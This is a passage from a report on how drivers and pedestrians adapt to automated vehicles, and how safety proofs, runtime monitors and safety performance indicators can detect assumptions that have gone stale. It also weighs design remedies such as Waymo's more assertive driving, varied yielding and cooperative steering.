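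None of these collision rates comes with a proof. In theory, a robot that plans for the full worst case should never collide if it starts from a state from which it can win the game. It still collided in 1.4 percent of trials, most likely because the game was too complex to solve exactly, so the researchers approximated the solution with reinforcement learning. They suggest verifying the result afterward for stronger assurance. Training SLIDE took 61 hours, compared with about five for the full worst case. No real people took part in the trials.

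### Guarantees that allow for a change of policy

A person in a game like this responds to the robot, but her way of responding never changes. Suppose a pedestrian's rule is to cross if a car is slowing down and is at least 20 m away. Whether she crosses depends on the car, but her rule stays the same. If she learns over six months that 12 m is enough, her rule has changed, and predictions based on the old one will be wrong for slowing cars between 12 and 20 m away.

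Two papers from late 2025 come closer to covering learning, because they deal with repeated changes to the robot's policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose rule for enlarging a car's safety radius resembles the buffer against cut-ins, aim to keep the probability of a safe encounter above a chosen level after every update, including the early ones. The engineers must start with a radius that they know is safe, and they must know how strongly pedestrians can react. The method then relies on a bound of the form

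$$\max_t \lVert y_t(\pi_{\text{new}}) - y_t(\pi_{\text{old}}) \rVert \le \beta_T \lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

where $y_t(\pi)$ describes where the pedestrian is and how she is moving at time $t$ if the car follows policy $\pi$, and $\beta_T$ limits how strongly she reacts over the whole encounter.

If the car's policy stays the same, the right-hand side is zero, so the bound implies that the pedestrian's behavior stays the same too. The bound therefore leaves out what people learn from a car whose policy never changes, as does the basic theory of performative prediction.

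In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) let a robot operate among other agents, measure how far those agents stray from its predictions, adjust its safety margins and repeat. They prove that this process converges if each change in the margins causes a small enough change in the agents' behavior. Their guarantee holds only once the process has converged. In simulations with two or three moving agents, their method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent compared with similar methods. The other agents were planning programs that reacted to the robot by fixed rules.

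Nobody appears to have published a safety guarantee for a robot among people whose responses to it change with experience, except by planning for the physical worst case. In principle, engineers could adapt Binny and Dixit's method by making each round last until people had got used to the robot. They would have to show that people's settled behavior depends only on the robot's current policy. This may not hold, because pedestrians who became bold around one version of a car might stay bold around a more assertive one. Engineers would also need to measure how much settled behavior shifts with each change in the margins. Each round could take months, during which people would share the street with a robot that the guarantee did not yet cover.

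## How can a stale assumption be noticed in time?

No published proof covers people who learn, except by planning for the physical worst case, so engineers have to keep checking a proof's assumptions after the machine enters service. The machine can do some of this checking with a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares sensor data with the proof's assumptions.

Aniculaesei and colleagues built a monitor for their delivery robot, whose safety proof assumes that obstacles move no faster than 0.2. If the fastest obstacle's speed rises from 0.15 to 0.25 after the robot enters service, the proof no longer applies. The robot brakes when the monitor detects an obstacle moving faster than 0.2.

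They tested this in simulation, assuming that obstacles move no faster than 0.2 m/s. Choosing a suitable distance at which the robot reacts reduced collisions, but some still happened when that distance was too short or the obstacles were too fast. A monitor can detect a broken assumption only after it has been broken, and by then the robot may have too little room to stop. If the robot needs two seconds to stop, an obstacle moving at 0.25 m/s covers 50 cm in that time instead of 40 cm, so the robot's buffer has to include the extra 10 cm.

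A monitor also cannot detect what people have become willing to do. It raises no alarm about an obstacle that could move at 0.25 m/s but is moving at 0.18 m/s. Likewise, a car can detect a pedestrian who steps out too close, but not that people across the city are now more willing to do so. The company has to combine observations from many cars to find that out.

### One violation or a trend?

A single observation can refute an assumption about a limit. If a proof assumes that nobody ever cuts in closer than 3 m, one cut-in at 2 m shows that the assumption is false. But if the proof assumes only that such cut-ins are rare, it already allows for some of them, so one more proves little.

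*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) gives the example of a company that budgets for one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. Suppose its fleet has driven 10 million km. If the budget is right, there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one incident by then, so a single incident would not be very surprising. The chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent, so a second incident would be strong evidence that the budget is wrong. If the two incidents involve different cars, the company can detect this only by combining their data.

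### Safety performance indicators

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) first published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. Its scope, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes "changes in behaviors" over a product's lifetime. The standard requires developers to use *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), which tie measurements to claims in the safety case.

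Koopman and Kane count a measurement as a safety performance indicator (SPI) only when it has a threshold and a claim that depends on it. For example, the share of objects that one camera misses is not an SPI until engineers have worked out how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Koopman and Kane treat the claim as false once the measurement crosses the threshold. If the measurement comes from a sample, however, crossing the threshold only puts the claim in doubt, because a sample will sometimes cross it by chance.

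Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators are meant to warn of it beforehand. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also points out that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine. If drivers cut in at the same distance as before but brake harder afterward, an indicator that measures only the distance won't change.

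Ratiu and colleagues say that before a company can rely on its indicators, it must show that they cover the safety case well enough, that it analyzes violations promptly, and that its responses work. They list 11 objections to the company's argument and propose indicators that would reveal whether the objections are right. For example, if a crash happens without any earlier indicator having crossed its threshold, the company was measuring the wrong things. If an indicator is violated again before engineers have finished analyzing the last violation, they can't keep up. This is a useful way to test a monitoring program, but Ratiu and colleagues have yet to try it on a fleet.

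### Choosing which assumptions to watch

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes starting from the assumptions that make a system safe and finding a warning sign for each one that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She considers assumptions about human behavior especially vulnerable, since people tend to adapt. Measuring more things doesn't guarantee a warning. She says that NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and that none of them helped predict the loss.

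Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of an impending midair collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers assumed there would be at most 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles, a density they thought traffic might reach by 1990 and not exceed for the next 20 years. When an assumption has an expiry date like this, engineers know when to check it again.

The designers also assumed that pilots would obey TCAS over an air traffic controller, and that airlines would train them to. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after receiving conflicting instructions. The airline involved had gone a long time without giving its pilots this training, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking. A record of which airlines taught the rule could have revealed the problem before the collision.

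Researchers used a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the staff had not been using. The plant adopted 14. This is evidence that looking for broken assumptions turns up warning signs worth monitoring, but not that monitoring them prevents accidents.

### One indicator in full

Leveson wants each indicator to specify the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it fails. She also wants someone to be responsible for it, possibly outside the project, since project managers are under pressure to keep the system running. An indicator for cut-ins in one city might look like this:

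| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 51.8% of drivers who cut in on the company's cars leave a gap under 10 m |
| Signal | The share of gaps under 10 m in a random sample of 1,000 cut-ins each week |
| Threshold | More than 565 of the 1,000 |
| Response | Lower the cars' speed on the affected roads from 45 to 36 km/h, investigate the cause, and redo the safety analysis with the new gaps |
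| Deadline | Lower the speed within 24 hours, find the cause within two weeks, and finish the analysis before restoring the speed |
| Responsible person | The city's safety manager, by name, who can restrict the cars without asking the head of operations |

The 51.8 percent is the share of close cut-ins on human-driven cars in Waymo's recordings. The claim therefore amounts to assuming that drivers treat automated cars no worse than human-driven ones. In the earlier RSS example, an AV at about 45 km/h needed a gap of 10.7 m once the car in front had slowed to the same speed. At 36 km/h, it would need 8.1 m.

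If the true share is 51.8 percent, a weekly sample will cross the threshold by chance about once in 750 weeks. If the share has risen to 60 percent, the first sample will almost certainly cross the threshold. But if it has risen to only 54 percent, each sample has about a 5 percent chance of crossing it, so the company would take four months on average to notice.

Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast behavior is changing and how much change the safety case allows. Suppose the company has shown that its cars are acceptably safe at 60 percent, and the share is rising by half a point a week. Once the share passes 56.5 percent, the company has about seven weeks to detect the change and respond before it reaches 60. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that act in the physical world, warns that monitoring offers limited protection when it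 detects a change too late. The company should therefore use a calculation like this one to set its deadline, rather than base it on how long its meetings usually take.

### How much driving does it take to notice?

In the same recordings, 68.0 percent of the gaps in front of Waymos were under 10 m. An engineer who expects a share of $p_0$ when the true share is $p_1$ needs about this many cut-ins to tell the difference:

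$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change (the power). With $p_0 = 0.518$ and $p_1 = 0.680$, the result is 72 cut-ins.

For serious crashes, which are much rarer, the table uses Koopman and Kane's example budget of one incident per 100 million km, with the same significance level and power.

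| Change | Observations needed | Approximate hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Close cut-ins rise from 51.8% to 68.0% | 72 cut-ins | 7 |
| Close cut-ins rise from 51.8% to 56.8% | 780 cut-ins | 72 |
| Close cut-ins rise from 51.8% to 52.8% | About 20,000 cut-ins | 1,800 |
| Serious crashes double | About 1 billion km | 25 million |
| Serious crashes rise by 31% | About 9 billion km | 220 million |

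The hours in the table assume an average speed of 40 km/h and 11 cut-ins per hour, the rate in the Waymo study's recordings. Ordinary driving may well produce fewer. Even so, data from 100 cars each driving 18 hours a day could reveal a one-percentage-point change in close cut-ins in about a day, but would take 38 years to reveal that serious crashes had doubled. The last row shows the same relative increase as the rise from 51.8 to 68.0 percent.

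The formula treats each cut-in as independent, but cut-ins on the same road during the same rush hour tend to be alike, so it somewhat overstates how much information they provide. If they come in groups of 20 with a correlation of just 0.05 within each group, the engineer needs nearly twice as many as the formula gives.

The formula also treats 51.8 percent as exact, which is fine for checking whether drivers have exceeded the figure in the safety case. But the figure is an estimate from 3,172 cut-ins, so the true share for human-driven cars could easily be 1.7 points higher or lower. Detecting a one-point difference in this share between human-driven and autonomous cars would require about 39,000 cut-ins for each.

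An indicator can measure the wrong thing even when there is plenty of data. In front of Waymos, gaps under 10 m were more common, but gaps under 5 m were less common. If the proof fails only below 5 m, the indicator in the example would raise an alarm about drivers who were leaving enough room. Engineers should base the indicator's distance threshold on the proof and check from time to time that the indicator predicts dangerous encounters.

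### What can hide a trend

A company that combines data from several cities can miss a change in one of them. Suppose 60 percent of cut-ins in its first city are close. Over a year, that share rises to 70 percent, and the company expands to a second city where the share is 40 percent. If half the cut-ins now happen in the second city, the combined share falls to 55 percent, even though drivers in the first city have become bolder.

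Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address a similar problem in software that recognizes objects. They give each component a separate contract, with its own evidence, for each situation, such as a rainy night with little wind. In a test on detecting people, this revealed weaknesses that a single failure rate had hidden. A company could do the same for cut-ins in each city, but it would need far more data: about 62,000 cut-ins to detect a five-point rise in each of eight situations in ten cities. Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, but it would change as people learned.

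Software updates make trends harder to interpret. If close cut-ins increase after an update, drivers may have become bolder, or the cars may be leaving more room. The company could keep the old software on some cars in the same city and compare them with the updated ones. The comparison would show how drivers react to each version during an encounter, but it would be much worse at showing what they learn over months, because drivers who can't tell the versions apart will apply what they learn from one to the other.

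The company's choice of baseline also matters. If it compares each quarter with the one before, a rise of one point per quarter will never look alarming, even though it takes the share from 51.8 to almost 68 percent in four years. A fixed baseline avoids this, but only if the company measured it before people began to adapt. A company that measures its baseline a year after launch may already be treating bolder behavior as normal.

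Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because robotaxi companies don't appear to publish indicators of how other people behave around their cars. The public dataset behind the cut-in shares is an exception, but its recordings are several years old. The United Nations' approach to assessing automated driving includes monitoring and reporting after a vehicle enters service. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says this should give an early indication if a system responds differently from the one that passed its safety assessment. It also says interactions with other road users are expected to change. Regulators would also need data on those interactions, because a car can respond exactly as it did in its tests while the drivers around it become bolder.

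### What should happen when an assumption fails

Once an assumption fails, the company can no longer use the proof to justify keeping its cars on the road. It may have other grounds, such as spare margin in the safety case, but it must state them. Stopping every car may not be the safest response, since a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a hazard. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses, from lowering speeds to keeping the cars out of certain areas to taking the whole fleet off the road.

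The company also has to repair the safety case. Keeping a safety case up to date throughout a system's life is called *continuous assurance*. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that marks a claim as "reopened" when a monitor detects a broken assumption. Engineers would then work out which other claims are affected and decide which evidence to replace first, based on its cost and its importance for safety. So far the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment, which they demonstrated on a robot that inspects nuclear sites.

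Some of this evidence is easy to replace because a computer can repeat a proof with a new number, but evidence about people takes longer to replace, and the old evidence may count for little. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much an AV's winter driving record in a city should count when it keeps driving there in summer. In their example, if an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 in summer. An assessor who suspects that drivers have grown bolder has no basis for that 90 percent, so the old evidence would count for even less.

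Another proposal is to update confidence in each claim automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that raises confidence gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold and lowers it immediately after a violation. Under an ordinary statistical update, one failure after 10,000 successes would lower the estimated success rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. The paper's rule reacts faster, which makes sense for the traffic-cone detector it was tested on. It is less suitable for slow changes in people's behavior. If the share of close cut-ins rose slowly toward the threshold for a year without crossing it, the rule would raise confidence in the claim all year.

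The most tempting response to an alarm is to move the threshold. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, the chemical plant turned off the refrigeration that kept its tanks cool. Leveson describes how it then raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. A robotaxi company would be doing much the same if it found that 60 percent of cut-ins were now close and changed its claim to match. Changing the figure is legitimate only after the company has shown that its cars are safe at 60 percent, or has modified them so that they are.

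If the response changes how the cars drive, people may adapt again. Lowering the speed to 36 km/h shortens the gap that an AV needs, but it also gives drivers behind the AV more reason to overtake and cut in. The safety manager should expect the weekly figures to shift after the change, and keep the lower speed only if it makes unsafe gaps less common.

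## Can machines be designed so that people do not adapt against them?

A company could look for a driving style that people gain nothing by adapting to, instead of changing how its cars drive after every alarm. Waymo has moved in roughly that direction, although it gave a different reason.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's early cars were extremely polite. The Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said in a radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that if one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it would always let the other go first. By mid-2025 this was changing. SFist (2025) describes cars that began to roll forward at a crosswalk before a pedestrian had quite cleared the road. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that assertive cars are more predictable,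 and that the company's data, which SFist had not seen, showed the cars had become safer.

In December 2025, Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said it could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

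Bindley compared the cars to a nice guy "tired of being taken advantage of," but the company did not give this as its reason for the change, and Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting the cars. The change is therefore not evidence that exploitation was common, though people would have less to gain from exploiting more assertive cars.

Other people noticed the difference. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now thinks they maneuver as well as an Uber driver, but they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it started to accelerate, which caught him off guard. In San Bruno, two police officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but California law did not yet let them ticket a car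 without a driver. Waymo says it designs its cars to follow the rules of the road.

These are a few people's accounts, and some of what they noticed was not new. A year earlier, Fowler had recorded Waymos driving past him at a crosswalk.

In early 2026, The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* reported at least 24 violations involving Waymos and school buses in Austin, Texas, since the start of the school year. At least four came after a software recall meant to fix the problem. Experts told The Verge they were worried because Waymo has been pushing for more assertive driving, and a car that drives more like a person may pick up people's bad habits. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects instead that the violations happen because Waymo is relying more on a single learned model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions,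 and less on separate modules with explicit safety rules. Waymo did not comment, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

On November 11, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state cited repeated entries into construction zones and a Waymo that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The state did not cite assertive driving, though a more timid car might have stayed behind the officers.

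The change has not caused an obvious rise in injuries. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives Waymo's estimate that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. But that figure combines the years when the cars drove politely with the months after they became more assertive, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the change.

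### People who learned how the old cars behaved

Schreiber was in no danger, but his surprise shows how a software update can renew the problem of adaptation. If people have learned to expect Waymos to wait, new software can make that expectation wrong overnight.

Suppose a driver always goes first when he and a Waymo reach a four-way stop together, because the Waymo has always waited. After an update, it waits only six times in ten. If his estimate of how often it waits moves a tenth of the way toward the new rate at each encounter, it will take about 13 encounters to fall from 100 to 70 percent, or three months at one encounter a week. If he keeps going first during that time, both cars will set off together about five times.

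The people with the most experience of the older Waymos may be most at risk from the new, more assertive ones, because they may expect the new cars to drive like the old ones, a mistake that a newcomer who treats a Waymo like any other car would not make. A safety proof for the assertive car has to assume that these people have noticed the change.

A robotaxi company could help by gradually introducing changes to when its cars give way, and by announcing them. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, argues that a few fleets are easier to regulate than millions of individual drivers. If so, regulators could reasonably require the company to tell the public before making these changes.

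### What each remedy assumes

Each remedy protects one of a safety proof's assumptions about people but adds another.

| Remedy | Assumption it protects | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A small real risk that the car won't yield | Pedestrians don't step out too close for the car to stop | Everyone knows about the risk and can act on it |
| Varied responses | People don't count on the car to give way | People can cope with a car they can't predict |
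| Unmarked vehicles | People treat the AV like any other car | People can't recognize it in other ways and don't need to |
| Driving that responds to others | People treat the AV as they treat human drivers | People keep behaving as they did in the training data |
| Penalties | People obey the traffic rules | People expect to get caught |
| Separated lanes | Nobody steps or cuts in front of the AV | The barriers work, and the AV can handle anyone who has to be there |
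| Social norms | People don't abuse the AV's caution | The norm spreads and lasts |
| Cameras that watch the driver | The driver watches the road | A driver who looks at the road notices hazards |
| Lockouts | The driver responds to reminders | The driver wants to keep the automation and can drive safely without it |
| Shared steering | The driver steps in when necessary | The driver steers correctly and knows what the car is doing |

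A remedy is worthwhile only if the new assumption is easier to defend than the old one.

### Should a car be slightly dangerous?

The car in Sequential Chicken deters pedestrians with a small risk that it won't yield. With the invented payoffs for Millard-Ball's simpler game, a risk of about one in a million is enough to make a pedestrian wait.

But she could not learn about such a small risk from experience. If she stepped out in front of these cars 1,000 times, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that none would hit her. The company would have to advertise the danger or increase it until people noticed the casualties.

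*Regulating Robotaxis* says that the leading robotaxi company provides over 400,000 trips a week. If one person stepped out in front of a car on each trip and nobody took the threat seriously, the cars would hit about 21 people a year. If the threat worked, they would hit far fewer, but the victims would tend to be people it could not deter, such as small children.

The main ethical objection to keeping people cautious through danger is that it knowingly exposes them to avoidable harm. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accuses Waymo of doing this to schoolchildren by continuing to operate near buses. He is writing about software errors, but his objection would apply even more strongly to a risk that a company created on purpose.

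Defenders of deterrence can reply that pedestrians already wait partly because a car might not stop, as Changing Lanes' opinion essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues. The essay predicts that if AVs remove that risk and nothing replaces it, people will step into the road so often that buses and ambulances get stuck. Passengers in a hurry would abandon robotaxis, and cities would lose some of the safety that robotaxis could bring. The essay gives no figures for how often people exploit robotaxis now, and it opposes physical deterrents because innocent people would suffer.

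Even if the essay is right about the drawbacks of always yielding, a car can avoid them without hurting anyone. It can take its turn at a four-way stop and still brake for a driver who goes out of turn. That driver loses a few seconds, and Evans's comparison of small fines with the risk of death suggests that minor, frequent losses can be a good deterrent. This works less well against the pedestrians Millard-Ball describes, because they can still make the car stop as long as it brakes for anyone who steps out.

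### Varied responses and unmarked cars

A car could also vary when it gives way, as long as either choice was safe. Suppose that a driver who goes first at a four-way stop saves 3 seconds if the AV waits, but loses 6 seconds if it also goes and both have to brake. If the AV waits with probability $q$, he gains on average by going only when

$$3q > 6(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above two-thirds. An AV that waited half the time would give him no reason to push ahead. But if he still went half the time, both would set off together in a quarter of these encounters. Nobody appears to have tested random yielding in real traffic. It also conflicts with Margines's argument for assertive driving, which is that other people can predict what an assertive car will do.

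Removing an AV's markings might stop people from applying what they have learned about AVs. Drivers in Reddy's simulator applied it within minutes when the AVs were yellow. On Maryland freeways, however, "self-driving" signs had no clear effect on cut-ins, so removing signs might achieve little where people have no experience of AVs. A Waymo would also be hard to disguise because it has sensors on its roof and nobody in the driver's seat.

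If the disguise worked, pedestrians might make the same mistake as Thompson and colleagues' simulated cyclists, who sometimes took human-driven cars for AVs.

Some people also need to know that a car is automated. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) advises residents how to behave near driverless cars, partly because there is no driver to make eye contact with. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that Waymos have trouble when police officers direct traffic by hand. Officers can allow for this only if they can tell that a car is automated.

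### Driving that responds to other drivers

An AV can also decide whether to yield by watching what the other driver does. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, compared this approach with always yielding and never yielding. Fifty people drove in virtual reality, using a steering wheel and pedals, and met an AV at an intersection with yield signs. The AV matched their speed as they approached, so both would arrive at about the same time. The responsive AV used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to predict which car would cross first, and it kept checking whether it could go.

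Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, reanalyzed the data. Their trial counts give the share of encounters in which the human went first:

| Who had the right of way | AV always yields | AV responds | AV never yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AV | 72% | 45% | 4% |
| The human | 81% | 69% | 5% |
| Unclear | 73% | 60% | 6% |

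People went ahead of the AV that always yielded almost as often when it had the right of way as when they had it. Right of way mattered much more with the responsive AV, which went first more often when it had the right of way and still usually let people go when they had it. This leaves people less to exploit. Yang and colleagues also found that people had better experiences with the responsive AV, with less stress and hesitation.

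*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) found that human drivers sometimes compete for priority without necessarily making an encounter less safe. It suggests that a car that always cooperates might not be socially acceptable.

The simulator results partly reflect how the researchers programmed the AVs, since drivers can't easily go ahead of a car that never yields. They also don't show what people would do after months of practice. If the responsive AV gives way to drivers who look likely to go first, drivers might learn to approach faster to make it wait.

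### Penalties, barriers and manners

Instead of redesigning the car, cities could reduce what people gain by exploiting it. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers using robotaxi footage to fine people who get in the cars' way. The essay calls this politically impossible in the West, where several places have recently decriminalized jaywalking, including California in 2023 and New York City in 2024. Meanwhile, SFist reports that new rules in California let police cite the companies that operate AVs.

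School-bus violations in Austin provide some evidence, though weak, that people learn from penalties. According to The Autopian, about 98 percent of people who received one violation did not receive another during the period studied. But if a typical offender had only a 2 percent chance of getting caught again in that period, the figure would be the same even if nobody had learned anything. A better test would compare penalized drivers with similar drivers who had broken the rule without getting a penalty.

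Separated lanes are the most robust remedy in principle, because a fence stops pedestrians regardless of what they have learned about AVs. According to *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, such lanes would probably be expensive and take years or decades to build in existing cities. Even then, some people would have to enter the lanes. Freeways already keep pedestrians away from cars, but Waymo still had trouble there with construction zones and police.

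The essay favors social norms. It compares exploiting a robotaxi to smoking in a restaurant, which it says became unacceptable mainly because people came to see smoking there as inconsiderate. Smoking laws also changed, so the comparison is weak evidence that a norm would be enough by itself. The essay also suggests reminding people that they may be delaying a passenger, such as a nurse on her way to work. This might help, because the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' experiments felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI agents. It would not help when the robotaxi is empty.

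### Keeping supervising drivers involved

Partial automation requires a different remedy, because the safety argument depends partly on the driver's attention. IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* calls for escalating alerts and for systems that make sure drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it.

Cameras can catch some inattentive drivers whom a steering-wheel sensor misses, though Ford's system accepted very brief glances at the road before the San Antonio crash. Makers could require longer glances before the timer resets, but a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

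Lockouts give drivers a reason to respond to reminders, but the Tesla study showed that drivers can respond without watching the road between reminders. A lockout also forces a driver who may be drowsy or distracted to steer without help.

Stricter safeguards might not put buyers off. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers seem to prefer features that require them to stay engaged.

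Engineers can also make it easier for the driver to take part by using *cooperative steering*, which lets the driver move the car within its lane without switching off the automation. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while those from Tesla and General Motors stopped centering the car when the driver steered.

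IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes the survey, in which 1,260 owners watched videos of highway driving and said what they would do. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with the other owners.

| Situation in the video | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep their hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
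| Passing a trailer at the edge of the next lane | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Most owners thought their system was cooperative, whether or not it was, so its design may have influenced their habits without their realizing it. Alexandra Mueller of IIHS suggests that drivers are less willing to step in if they have to reactivate the system every time they do.

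The survey is weaker evidence than a driving study because people only said what they would do. Each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so hands-free driving alone is unlikely to explain the results. But people choose their cars, and Ford and Nissan owners may differ from Tesla and General Motors owners in other ways. The percentages are also relative, so "48 percent less likely" could mean a drop from 50 to 26 percent or from 10 to about 5 percent.

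Owners' confusion about their systems is itself a hazard. A Tesla driver who steers around a pothole may not realize that the car has stopped keeping itself in the lane.

Cooperative steering could also lead drivers to adapt in a different way. In the Delft simulator, steering guidance that kept drivers involved also encouraged them to speed, so a road trial of cooperative steering would need to record drivers' speed as well as their hand position.
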